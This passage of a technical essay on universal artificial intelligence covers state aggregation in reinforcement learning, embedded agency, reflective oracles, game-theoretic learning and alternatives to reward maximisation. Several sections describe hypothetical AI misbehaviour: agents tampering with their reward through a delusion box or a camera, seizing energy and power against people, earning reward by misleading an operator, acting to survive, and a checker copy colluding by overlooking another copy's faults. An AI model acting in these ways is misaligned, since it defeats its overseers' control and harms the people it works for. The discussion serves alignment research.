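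In 2011, Odalric-Ambrym Maillard, Rémi Munos and Daniil Ryabko studied the harder case, in which the agent has a list of maps and knows that at least one of them yields a Markov decision process, but not which one. They proved that the agent's regret grows roughly like n^(2/3) over n steps. A later algorithm, from a group that included Ronald Ortner, improved this to about n^(1/2). If we ignore constants, this reduces the regret over a million steps from 10,000 units of reward to 1,000.

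The later algorithm estimates the highest average reward that each map could plausibly allow, follows the most promising map, and abandons it if the actual reward falls too far short of the estimate. A wrong map may produce an estimate that the agent can't achieve. With a correct map, the reward will very probably come close enough to the estimate, so the agent is unlikely to reject it.

As in the earlier results on regret, the agent must be able to recover from its mistakes. The bounds also depend on someone having put a good map on the list, a step that feature reinforcement learning was meant to automate.

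### Merging histories of equal value

The regret bounds require a map that makes the process Markov, and the 2009 criterion favours maps that come close to doing so. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) shows that the Markov requirement is much stricter than necessary.

Let Q*(h, a) be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a after history h and acts optimally from then on. Suppose a map gives two histories the same state only if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. The merged process may still be far from Markov. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, one history might lead to a reward of 0.9 now and 0 at the next step, and another to 0 now and 1 at the next step. If everything afterwards is the same, the two histories have equal value even though their next rewards differ.

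The agent can still pretend that the process is Markov. It averages the transitions and rewards over all the histories that share a state and solves the resulting decision process. Let δ be the largest error in the values it obtains. Merging histories adds an error of at most ε, and errors about the next state carry over with a factor of γ, the discount factor. So

δ ≤ ε + γδ, which gives δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

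An agent that relies on these values may choose an action up to 2δ worse than the best one. Over the whole future, the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². The result holds for any weights in the averages, which is useful because in practice the weights depend on how the agent happened to behave while learning.

The theorem also limits how many states any problem needs. Round each action's Q* value down to a multiple of ε and use the list of rounded values as the state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent may lose at most ε′ in total, the number of states is at most

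(3/(ε′(1 − γ)³))^A

where A is the number of actions. The bound does not depend on the environment at all, however complicated its observations are. It is also very large. With γ = 0.99, values go up to 100, and an agent with two actions that may lose 1 unit needs up to 9 × 10^12 states. With ten actions, the bound is about 6 × 10^64.

Merging histories just because they have the same best action can go wrong. Hutter gives an example with two situations and an agent that cares only about the next reward:

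| | Reward for action α | Reward for action β |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Situation 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

α is better in both situations, but it always leads to situation 0, while β leads to each situation half the time. If a map merges them, an agent that keeps playing α sees an average reward of 1/6, and one that keeps playing β sees an average of 1/4. The merged model therefore recommends β, the worse action in both cases.

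If the merged histories have exactly the same optimal value and the same best action, the merged model recommends the right action. Hutter could not prove a bound on the loss when the values are only close. With such a bound, the number of states would be proportional to A instead of exponential in A.

Hutter acknowledges that this approach is circular, because the ideal map depends on Q*, and an agent that knew Q* would already know how to act. The agent can't detect a bad map from the merged model either, because even a single-state map gives a consistent set of values. Hutter suggests comparing a map with a finer one and merging states only if the finer map gives them the same values and best actions. *An Adaptive State Aggregation Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) avoids the circularity in another way, by grouping states whose current estimated values are close and regrouping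 them as the estimates improve. The algorithm is a planning method, however, and needs a model or simulator of a process that is already Markov.

In 2018, Sultan Javed Majeed and Hutter extended the theory by proving that Q-learning can converge on merged states even if the process is not Markov and has infinitely many underlying states. They showed that the necessary and sufficient condition is that all histories with the same state have the same Q* values. This helps explain why Q-learning often works outside the setting covered by its original convergence proof.

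*Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduces the exponent A by splitting each action into a series of binary choices. An agent with 1,024 actions makes ten such choices per step. If γ is 0.99 per step, it is about 0.999 per choice, and Hutter's bound for a loss of 1 unit falls from about 10^6,633 states to about 10^19, which is still far too many to store in a table.

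### Why practice moved to neural networks

By 2014, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter were trying to apply feature reinforcement learning to Atari games. Researchers at DeepMind had already trained a neural network to play several of these games directly from the screen. A crude, fixed map reduced the history to the last four frames, but the network learned which features of those frames mattered.

A network has two practical advantages over a search through trees. Training adjusts all its parameters at once, while the search tries one split or merger at a time. The network also applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones, whereas each new state in a table starts without any data. However, most of the guarantees no longer apply.

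Later systems came closer to Hutter's idea of ignoring information that does not help predict rewards. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) compresses its observations into an internal state, from which it learns to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves without having to reconstruct the screen. In 2020 Max Schwarzer and colleagues trained Atari agents to predict their own future internal states, a method they called self-predictive representations.

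Such an agent predicts its next state from its current state and action, much as Hutter's criterion codes states. Both approaches can fail in the same way. A network that maps every observation to the same state predicts its next state perfectly, and a map with one state has a state code of zero bits. Hutter's criterion penalizes such a map because its code for the rewards is long. Neural methods can also train the state to predict rewards or values, and many hold the target state fixed while they adjust the prediction.

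*Bridging State and History Representations* (2024), by Tianwei Ni and colleagues, sorts representations by what they retain. The most detailed can predict future observations, those in the middle can predict rewards and their own next states, and the coarsest retain only Q*, the optimal action values. AIXI's beliefs are the most detailed kind, Hutter's 2009 criterion is designed to find the middle kind, and his 2014 theorem permits the coarsest. The neural methods probably resemble feature reinforcement learning mainly because both draw on older work on merging the states of a known decision process. There is little sign that they grew out of it.

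The programme's theory has lasted better than its algorithms. It produced a precise criterion for a good map and showed that a useful state need not be Markov. The regret bounds show that an agent can choose well from a given list of maps. But in 2014 Hutter still had no algorithm with a performance guarantee for learning a map when no candidate made the process Markov, and researchers largely turned to neural networks to find good maps in practice.

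### What explicit states show an overseer

A person overseeing an agent with a small table of states can check which situations the agent distinguishes. Suppose the agent can tell from one history that someone is watching and from another that nobody is. If the map from histories to states assigns both to the same state, a policy that depends only on the state must choose its action in the same way in both. If the map assigns them to different states, the overseer knows where to look for a difference in behaviour. A neural network has no such table to inspect, and a table with 9 × 10^12 entries would be too large for anyone to read.

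Merging histories by value removes much of the information an overseer would want. Suppose an agent can earn 0.6 per step either by doing its job or by misleading its operator, and every action has the same Q* value in both situations. The 2014 theorem allows a single state for both, so the table shows the expected reward but not how the agent is earning it. If the operator later adds a penalty for deception, the agent will need a new map, because its states don't separate honest work from deception.

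The 2009 criterion retains more because its states have to predict individual rewards and later states. But it still ignores harm that never affects the reward, just as it ignores the right-hand lamp. A designer could use the same formula to make the map predict a record of harmful incidents as well as the reward. The criterion would then favour states that distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones, but only for the types of harm the designer thought to record.

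## When the agent is part of the world it models

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses the buttons, but nothing in the game can change how she thinks. In AIXI's formula, actions go into the environment and observations and rewards come out, but whatever chooses the actions is outside the environment. A real robot's computer is part of the environment the robot has to reason about.

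Critics attribute three failures to this clean boundary. The failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

### Equals, anvils and batteries

AIXI cannot represent itself, because its hypotheses do not include a world that contains AIXI or an equally powerful agent. This does limited harm to prediction, since M still does nearly as well as any computable predictor. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent whose hypotheses are all false may keep changing its mind forever, and that the known optimality theorems for AIXI's actions assume that one of its hypotheses is true.

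In what is called the anvil problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened, because it cannot represent an outside event that changes its own computation. This is partly unfair, because AIXI can learn that a broken camera shows nothing and that a cut wire stops an arm from moving, which are facts about what it observes and what its actions achieve. Damage to the processor is different, because a hypothesis that simulates the room has to feed AIXI's actions into the wires that lead out of its computer, and it keeps feeding them in after the anvil has crushed the computer.

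Suppose a robot running AIXI gets a reward of 0.6 each time it pulls the right-hand lever. Drinking a bottle of fluid would give it a single reward of 1 but short-circuit its processor, so that it could only pull the left-hand lever, which gives no reward. AIXI expects to drink the fluid and then go back to the right-hand lever, so it drinks. One of its hypotheses is that neither lever gives a reward after the drink, which would predict its rewards correctly. But AIXI has no reason to favour that hypothesis before drinking, and afterwards the hardware no longer runs AIXI.

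In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter interpreted the semimeasure's shortfall as the probability that AIXI dies. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids actions it expects to kill it. But the shortfall comes from programs that stop printing, and need not match what would destroy the actual machine.

AIXI also ignores the time and energy that thinking takes. The environment stays fixed while AIXI evaluates every possible future, and AIXI cannot choose how long to think. A robot with a limited battery, however, should sometimes accept a decent plan instead of searching for a better one.

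### Putting the agent inside

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring began to formalise these problems in 2011, with versions of AIXI that could rewrite their own programs. In a test they call the "Simpleton Gambit", the environment offers the agent high rewards if it turns itself into a program that always takes the same action. A reward maximiser accepts if it believes the offer, because it puts no value on staying intelligent.

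In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), they went further. The environment now runs the agent's program, can alter it, and limits its memory and computing time. In simplified form, the best agent is

π* = arg max(π) Σ(q) w(q) U(q, π)

Here π ranges over programs of at most l bits, and q ranges over possible universes with prior weights w(q). U(q, π) is the expected utility of what follows if universe q starts with π inside it. π scores lower if an anvil destroys it or if its calculations take too long.

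This definition covers all three failures, but the embedded program does not do the maximisation itself. Demski and Garrabrant object that the definition describes a superintelligent designer who stands outside the universe and picks an agent to put in it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

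Demski and Garrabrant describe an embedded agent as one that has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. One problem that follows is how such an agent can trust its successors. Another is that an agent able to work out its own behaviour may reason badly about alternative actions.

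In one example, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each action would yield. If the program finds a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $0, the agent takes the $5.

1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the $10.
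3. The agent's formal system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if S has a proof, then S".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves S, and the agent takes the $5.

Random exploration helps if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Even then, it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it takes the same action as a policy. For example, a security guard who steals once at random may go unpunished, but nobody would hire a guard whose normal policy was to steal.

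### Two AIXIs in one game

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a reward of 1 if the choices match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. If both players are AIXIs, neither is among the other's hypotheses, so the assumption behind both players' guarantees fails. This is the grain of truth problem (item 5j), which Hutter ranked first in 2009.

Adding AIXI to the hypotheses does not help by itself, because the best agent for the larger class is usually even more powerful and falls outside it. A solution requires a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of agents who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face.

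Game theorists had been working on this since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such agents learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, while an ε-equilibrium allows a gain of at most ε.

Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Consider the class of strategies that cooperate until a chosen step, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting at step 10 does best to start at step 9, which is also a strategy in the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016)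 notes that adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is enough to put the best responses outside the class. Other researchers had proved that several desirable properties of such a class cannot all hold at once.

### A machine that does the opposite

The solution uses a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. It answers questions of the form "does machine T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" T may flip coins and consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

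Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine never outputs 1, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no also fails, because the machine then always outputs 1. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes with probability 1/2. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the case in which the oracle may randomise. If the threshold in the question is 0.3 instead, the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.7.

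The oracle also handles machines that may never produce an output. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.5 to 0.7. It thus divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, which turns the semimeasure into a probability measure.

An agent can choose between two actions by asking the oracle which has the higher value. If the values are equal, the oracle picks one, perhaps at random. Exact ties are one reason AIXI's choices may never settle, but they cause no problem here because the oracle breaks them. Ties also produce the randomness in matching pennies. A player who expects heads and tails to do equally well lets the oracle choose, which makes the choice as unpredictable as the equilibrium requires.

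A reflective oracle is less powerful than a device that decides which programs halt. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all questions. At stage k, it runs the machines for k steps and looks for answers to the first k questions, to a precision of 2^(−k), that are consistent with those runs. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries other answers. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the answers eventually settle.

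### What the oracle proves

Leike and colleagues study the class of all environments that machines with a given reflective oracle can compute. They show that this class contains a Bayesian mixture over itself, and that agents with access to the oracle can act optimally for that mixture. If two such agents play each other, each is part of an environment that the other considers possible. This meets the requirement in 5j, and the class also contains every computable strategy.

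An agent with a grain of truth can still fail to learn if its prior is bad. Leike and colleagues return to matching pennies with players who do not know the rules. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the time but could win every round by always playing heads, while player 2 could win every round by predicting player 1's pattern. Neither player changes strategy, because each has a dogmatic prior that makes it expect zero reward forever after any deviation.

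Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on hypotheses drawn at random from its beliefs, explores enough to avoid this. If every player uses it, then for any ε above zero, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best response tends to 1. The players do not need to know the game or how many opponents they have.

The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to its Bayesian agents, but did not construct the class of strategies that the theorem needs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) constructs that class and a single strategy in it that dominates all the others, in the sense in which M dominates its hypotheses. A player can use this strategy as its model of an unknown opponent. The 2025 paper also corrects the earlier claim that all players have to know that the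 others are Bayesian, and extends the theory to more than two actions. All its results hold with limit-computable agents.

| What the players know | Type of agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and one another's strategies | Optimal | An exact Nash equilibrium exists |
| The rules of a repeated game, with all moves visible | Bayesian | Play eventually resembles that of an ε-equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the strategies | Bayesian | May stay far from equilibrium forever |
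| Neither the game nor the strategies | Thompson sampling | Each is within ε of its best response, with probability tending to 1 |

An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two Thompson sampling agents may end up defecting forever in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium.

The more serious limitation is that all the agents must share one oracle, and different oracles can give different answers. For example, a machine could ask whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and then do what the oracle predicts. An oracle that always answers yes is consistent, and so is one that always answers no or one that flips a fair coin. Two drivers who each use an oracle to predict which side of the road the other will use can therefore coordinate if they have the same oracle, but may crash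 if they don't. Wyeth and colleagues say that equilibria arise naturally to the extent that it is natural to give the players a common oracle. The main part of 5j that remains open is how independently designed agents would come to share one. The theorems also give no learning rates.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

A more direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to extend the prior to cover the agent's own actions. Item 6b on Hutter's list is the question of what happens then. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent they call joint AIXI, which treats actions and percepts as one sequence and applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence. It predicts each percept from everything before it, including the agent's latest action.

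Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it gives equal weight to two worlds. In the first, only the left lever gives a reward of 1, and the agent pulls it with probability 0.9. In the second, only the right lever gives that reward, and the agent pulls it with probability 0.9. If joint AIXI assumes it will pull left, its belief in the first world rises to 0.9, so it expects a reward of 0.9. It expects the same from pulling right. Ordinary AIXI does not treat its own choice as evidence and expects 0.5 from either lever. Joint AIXI would be correct if the world generated its actions in this way, but its actions come from its own calculation.

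Researchers had mostly assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter prove one failure, in an environment where the reward copies the agent's last action. The actions and rewards again form the sequence of repeated bits, with actions in the odd places and rewards in the even ones. For some sequence of actions, the total probability that the joint model assigns to the true rewards tends to zero, while the probability under AIXI's own model stays above a fixed positive value.

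The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI picks its own, and in this environment it might play 1 forever. That sequence is computable, so the model would learn it perfectly. The theorem therefore shows that the joint model lacks a guarantee that AIXI's model has, but nobody knows whether joint AIXI ever behaves badly.

Normalising the joint model fixes the proven failure. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised version learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever actions are taken. They leave open whether the result extends to random environments, but think it unlikely. They also mention another version that updates its hypotheses on percepts only. Up to a constant factor, it gives every history of percepts at least as much probability as both AIXI's model and the joint model do. They do not study how an agent using it would behave.

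None of these theorems addresses the anvil problem or the resources that thinking uses. The joint model could learn that a damaged agent keeps repeating one action, but joint AIXI would ignore this when planning, because its planning formula, like AIXI's, assumes that it will pick the best action at every later step. The robot would therefore still drink the fluid. An agent that predicts its own later actions, as Self-AIXI does, would foresee getting stuck at the left-hand lever if it had learned what the fluid does.

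Wyeth and Hutter think reflective oracles are a better and perhaps underrated approach. An AIXI with such an oracle is as computable as the environments it considers, so it has no reason to treat its own actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

### Agents that expect similar agents to act alike

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself and how it learns. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and uses these predictions to plan.

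The universal prior then links the agent to others like it. Suppose the laws of a universe take 300 bits to describe and each of two agents takes 500. If the agents are unrelated, the total is 1,300 bits. If the second is a copy of the first, a 10-bit instruction can replace its description, and the total is 810. Given the first agent's program, the probability that the second is a copy is therefore about 2^(−10) instead of 2^(−500). Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy and its environment always share some information. They see this as the formal basis for the rule that similar agents behave similarly in similar situations. AI systems may be similar because they come from the same base model or have found the same solution to a task.

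This can change what the agent does in the prisoner's dilemma. The usual argument for defecting is that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. But an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the other player's choice compares the expected payoffs given each choice. If the other player makes the same choice with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p for cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) for defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7.

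Suppose the agent starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the other player is a copy of itself, and that any other player would match its choices half the time. Ten matching choices in a row raise the odds to about even. The probability of another match is then about 0.75, which is enough for the agent to cooperate.

Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, as opposed to causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about. Nash equilibrium belongs to the causal approach, so Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives:

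- In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others.
- In an *embedded equilibrium*, the policies are stable given the similarities that really exist between the agents.

They prove that their agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria if the agents have a grain of truth. They use reflective oracles to construct a universal prior that provides this grain of truth, and argue that this makes the agents' predictions of one another consistent at every level of "I think that you think".

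The guarantee is weaker than it may appear, because an agent can be wrong about the results of actions it never takes. Two copies of an agent may defect forever if each believes the other would not cooperate in return, since they never observe anything that would correct this belief. An agent may also make the opposite mistake and cooperate with an opponent whose choices have matched its own only by chance.

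An example from *Embedded Agency* shows a problem with treating one's own actions as evidence. An agent is confident that it always takes the left path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that such damage would have many other bad consequences. It therefore expects bad outcomes if it goes right, so it always goes left, even if the right path is better. An agent that predicts itself well is especially prone to this error, because it sees any unusual action as a sign of malfunction.

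People do not always want similar agents to cooperate. If a developer uses one copy of a model to check another's work, the same reasoning could give the checker a motive to overlook faults, because it would expect its copies to overlook faults too.

### Has embedding been addressed?

Genewein and colleagues name two shortcomings of AIXI in *From AGI to ASI*: it cannot regard itself as embedded, and it cannot consider other AIXIs. They write that the framework of Meulemans and colleagues has addressed both. (Hutter is an author of both papers.)

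The claim is fair for the first of the three failures. The new agents can represent themselves and other agents as powerful as they are, as long as they all use the same oracle.

The anvil problem is only partly solved. A hypothesis about a whole universe doesn't take the agent's actions as a separate input. It includes the agent's processor, so it can predict that a crushed processor will produce no more actions, and the agent could learn this by watching other machines break. The agent still has to work out which object in the universe is itself. It can't safely learn this by trial and error, as it can learn about levers, because one mistake about an anvil would destroy it. The convergence theorem doesn't ensure that it learns this before the first anvil falls, because the theorem is about predictions along the history the agent actually experiences.

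The agents still need unlimited computing power, which Demski and Garrabrant identified in 2019 as a major limitation of all agents based on reflective oracles. Such an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs at once, so it never has to decide which calculations are worth doing. Wyeth and Hutter make the same criticism of AIXI with a reflective oracle, and add that it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a faster processor, so the theory does little to explain why a real system would seek one or what it would do to get it.

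### Hypotheses that leave things out

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, rejects the assumption that the agent needs a complete and true hypothesis. An agent smaller than the world cannot hold an exact description of it, and enlarging the class of hypotheses only postpones the problem. In infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel from 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over the distributions in the set.

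For example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it" contains all distributions with that property, however complicated the odd-numbered bits are. If the real sequence has this pattern, the hypothesis is true even though it describes only half the bits. An agent that earns a reward of 1 for each correct prediction can then copy the previous bit for even-numbered bits and flip a coin for odd-numbered ones. This guarantees an expected average reward of 3/4 per bit, even if an opponent who cannot foresee the coin flips chooses the odd-numbered bits.

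The same approach gives a simple answer to matching pennies. If the agent assumes that its opponent might do anything, its best policy is to play heads and tails with equal probability, which guarantees an average payoff of 1/2. The agent needs neither a model of the opponent nor a shared oracle.

The framework's disadvantage is its pessimism. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who assumes that the opponent might do anything defects, because defecting guarantees a payoff of at least 1. To do better, the player needs a more informative hypothesis, such as "the other player usually copies my last move", and enough evidence to rely on it. A prior can include many such hypotheses, but the framework's guarantees are only as good as the worst case that a true hypothesis allows.

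Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) addresses the boundary between the agent and the world. Its hypotheses cover both the physical world and the outputs of programs, and a mathematical rule determines which programs a given world is running. The agent is one of those programs and has no special status. Its choice takes effect wherever the world runs that program, so the theory accounts for copies of the agent. An anvil falling on the agent's hardware matters because it can stop the world from running the agent.

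In the original version, the agent can never consider things worse because more programs run, which is an odd restriction on what it can want. It could not, for example, prefer that a program simulating someone's suffering not run, though most people would. Wyeth and Hutter consider the theory too far from AIXI to include in their analysis, so nobody has compared the two approaches theorem by theorem.

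Incomplete hypotheses may also make it easier to account for limited computing power, since an agent can use a simple rule about part of the world without simulating the rest. In 2024 Kosoy made some progress in a small setting by proving bounds on regret for slot machines whose payouts are known only to lie within certain sets, even when an adversary picks from those sets each time. These results are far from a theory of an agent that decides how to use its limited computing power, but unlike most theorems about embedded versions of AIXI, they limit how much the agent loses while it is still learning.

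## What should the agent maximise instead of a reward signal?

AIXI receives its reward along with its observations, so an agent that can change what it observes may be able to change its reward too. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users wanted to teach it. Wyeth now treats finding a replacement for the reward as a separate open problem.

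### An agent that writes its own inputs

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step the agent acts on the world and also gives the box a program, which the box applies to the world's output before the agent sees it. The paper compares four agents that differ mainly in what they maximise. All four have learned that such a box probably exists.

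- **Reward.** This agent tells the box to replace every reward with 1. Suppose it believes in the box with probability p and would otherwise earn an average reward of r. Using the box is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), so the agent uses the box at the latest when p passes 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.6, that is 71%.
- **A goal.** This agent wants its observations to show that it has reached some goal, and each step of delay halves the value. If three fake observations would do and the real goal takes ten steps, the agent uses the box once p passes 1/128.
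- **Correct predictions.** This agent tells the box to output something trivial, such as zeros forever, and predicts it perfectly.
- **Knowledge.** This agent tries to refute as many of its hypotheses as it can. Output that it wrote itself refutes nothing about the world, so it has no lasting use for the box.

Ring and Orseau describe these as arguments rather than proofs. The second agent is the most instructive because it has no reward signal. It maximises a function of its observations that its designer fixed, but it can still do so by using the box to alter those observations instead of achieving what the designer intended.

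The reward maximiser can use the box to change its reward and leave the rest of each percept alone, so its observations stay accurate. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. Once the box supplies a reward of 1 at every step, only damage to the code can lower the agent's reward. They argue that, in a simplified case, the optimal reward maximiser therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

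"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concludes that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. This is hard to accept, because under the paper's definition an unpredictable coin flip refutes about half of the remaining hypotheses by weight, so a screen of random static would satisfy the agent as well as a physics laboratory. Seeking knowledge also gives the agent no reason to keep people safe during its experiments.

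### Testing where the reward comes from

In 2022 Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a capable agent would discover by experiment that it can control its reward. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in their Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward.

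The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera records. The agent can test this by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose it receives 0.6 per step, has a discount factor of 0.99, and loses at most one step's reward by running the test. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent gains an extra 0.4 at every later step, a discounted total of 39.6. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of more than about 1.5%.

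The camera hypothesis is right, since the agent's program receives whatever the camera sees. From then on, the agent tries to make sure that the camera sees a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to guard against asteroids, cosmic rays and people who might remove the paper. The extra energy soon adds very little safety, but the agent has no better use for it. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would have to compete with the agent for every usable joule and would lose.

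The argument needs several assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from.
2. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
3. It understands the value of information and acts on it, and the test risks little reward.
4. Some course of action open to it would give it this much power.
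5. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a direct contest.

Many critics accept the first assumption but deny that an agent with a good theory of its reward must pursue reward. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* makes the best-known case for this. In training, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and the resulting network may have a different goal. It could predict that covering the camera would produce a 1 and have no motivation to cover it, much as someone can know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it.

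Cohen replies that if the tasks are varied enough and reward is the only guide to success, a policy can do well only by working out what produces reward and pursuing it. This argument is persuasive for an agent that must keep learning new tasks from reward. It is less persuasive for an agent that has never been able to earn reward by cheating, because wanting reward and wanting to do the task would have led to the same behaviour in training. Turner's objection does not apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition.

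A designer can also remove the motive for taking power, as with the myopic agent in the sealed room, whose reward is settled before the door opens.

### Goals about the world

Arbital's *Environmental goals* illustrates the underlying mistake with an example. The designers want an apricot on a plate, but they build an agent whose goal is to receive a certain percept. They expect a real apricot to be the only effective way to produce that percept, but a sufficiently capable agent will have other ways to produce it.

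Most utility functions over whole histories of actions and percepts are sums of rewards in another form, so maximising one may not improve on maximising a reward signal. The rewards can be defined using G, the lowest utility that any continuation of the history so far could have. The reward at each step is the increase in G, which is never negative because a longer history leaves fewer continuations. These rewards add up to the final value of G minus its initial value.

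A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of any history determines its utility to any desired accuracy. G then tends to the true utility, so the rewards reproduce it apart from a constant. The construction can fail for other functions. Suppose a history has utility 1 if a lamp is on infinitely often and 0 otherwise. No finite beginning guarantees that the lamp will be on infinitely often, so G stays at 0 and the agent never receives any reward.

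*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines a version of AIXI for any continuous utility function and shows that an optimal policy always exists. If the utility function is not continuous, there may be no optimal policy. For example, if waiting longer to press a button always gives more utility, there is no best time to press it.

So the reward format loses little generality. It matters more whether the agent can fake the evidence used to calculate its utility. Since actions are part of the history, a utility function could penalise an agent for programming the delusion box, but the designer would have to anticipate every form of tampering.

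Wyeth suggests letting the utility u(h, μ) depend on the true environment μ as well as on the history h. The agent doesn't know μ, so it averages over its hypotheses:

value of π = Σ(ν) w(ν) × (expected value of u(h, ν) if π acts in ν)

Suppose a robot can try to put an apricot on a plate, which works 90% of the time, or hold a photograph of one in front of its camera, which always produces the right image. If its utility depends on the camera image, fetching the apricot scores 0.9 and the photograph scores 1. If its utility depends on whether an apricot is on the plate under each of its hypotheses about the world, fetching still scores 0.9 but the photograph scores 0, so the robot gains nothing by fooling its camera.

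Bill Hibbard's "model-based utility functions" of 2012 follow a similar idea. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* presents them as the natural way to avoid wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward. Hibbard concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that a bad model causes much simpler failures, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. But even small errors can matter, because an agent that searches for the plan with the highest utility will tend to find plans that its model overrates. Wyeth raises the similar possibility that an agent may choose plans that are good in most of its hypotheses but bad in the real world.

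It is also unclear how to find the apricot in a hypothesis, because each ν assigns probabilities to percepts and contains no list of objects. One program might produce the robot's percepts by simulating an orchard, and another by copying stored images. If their percepts always match, they are the same ν. The utility function would therefore have to examine the programs themselves, and nobody has a general rule for recognising an apricot in an arbitrary program. Wyeth adds that chance events the agent never observes may matter to other people. Neither h nor μ records how those events turned out, so u can at best average over them.

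He expects this kind of utility to leave AIXI no harder to compute, but lists the claim as something to prove. The value is a sum with one term for each environment, so if a program can approximate every term from below, it can approximate the total from below too. This condition allows goals such as making an apricot appear, which a program can confirm once it happens, but excludes some natural goals, such as nobody ever coming to harm, which no program can ever confirm. Giving later harms less and less weight would avoid the difficulty, but the agent would then have less reason to prevent them.

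### Death or ignorance?

The hypotheses in AIXI's mixture are semimeasures, so the probabilities they assign to the next percept may sum to less than one after any history. An agent with a general utility function must assign a value to the missing probability.

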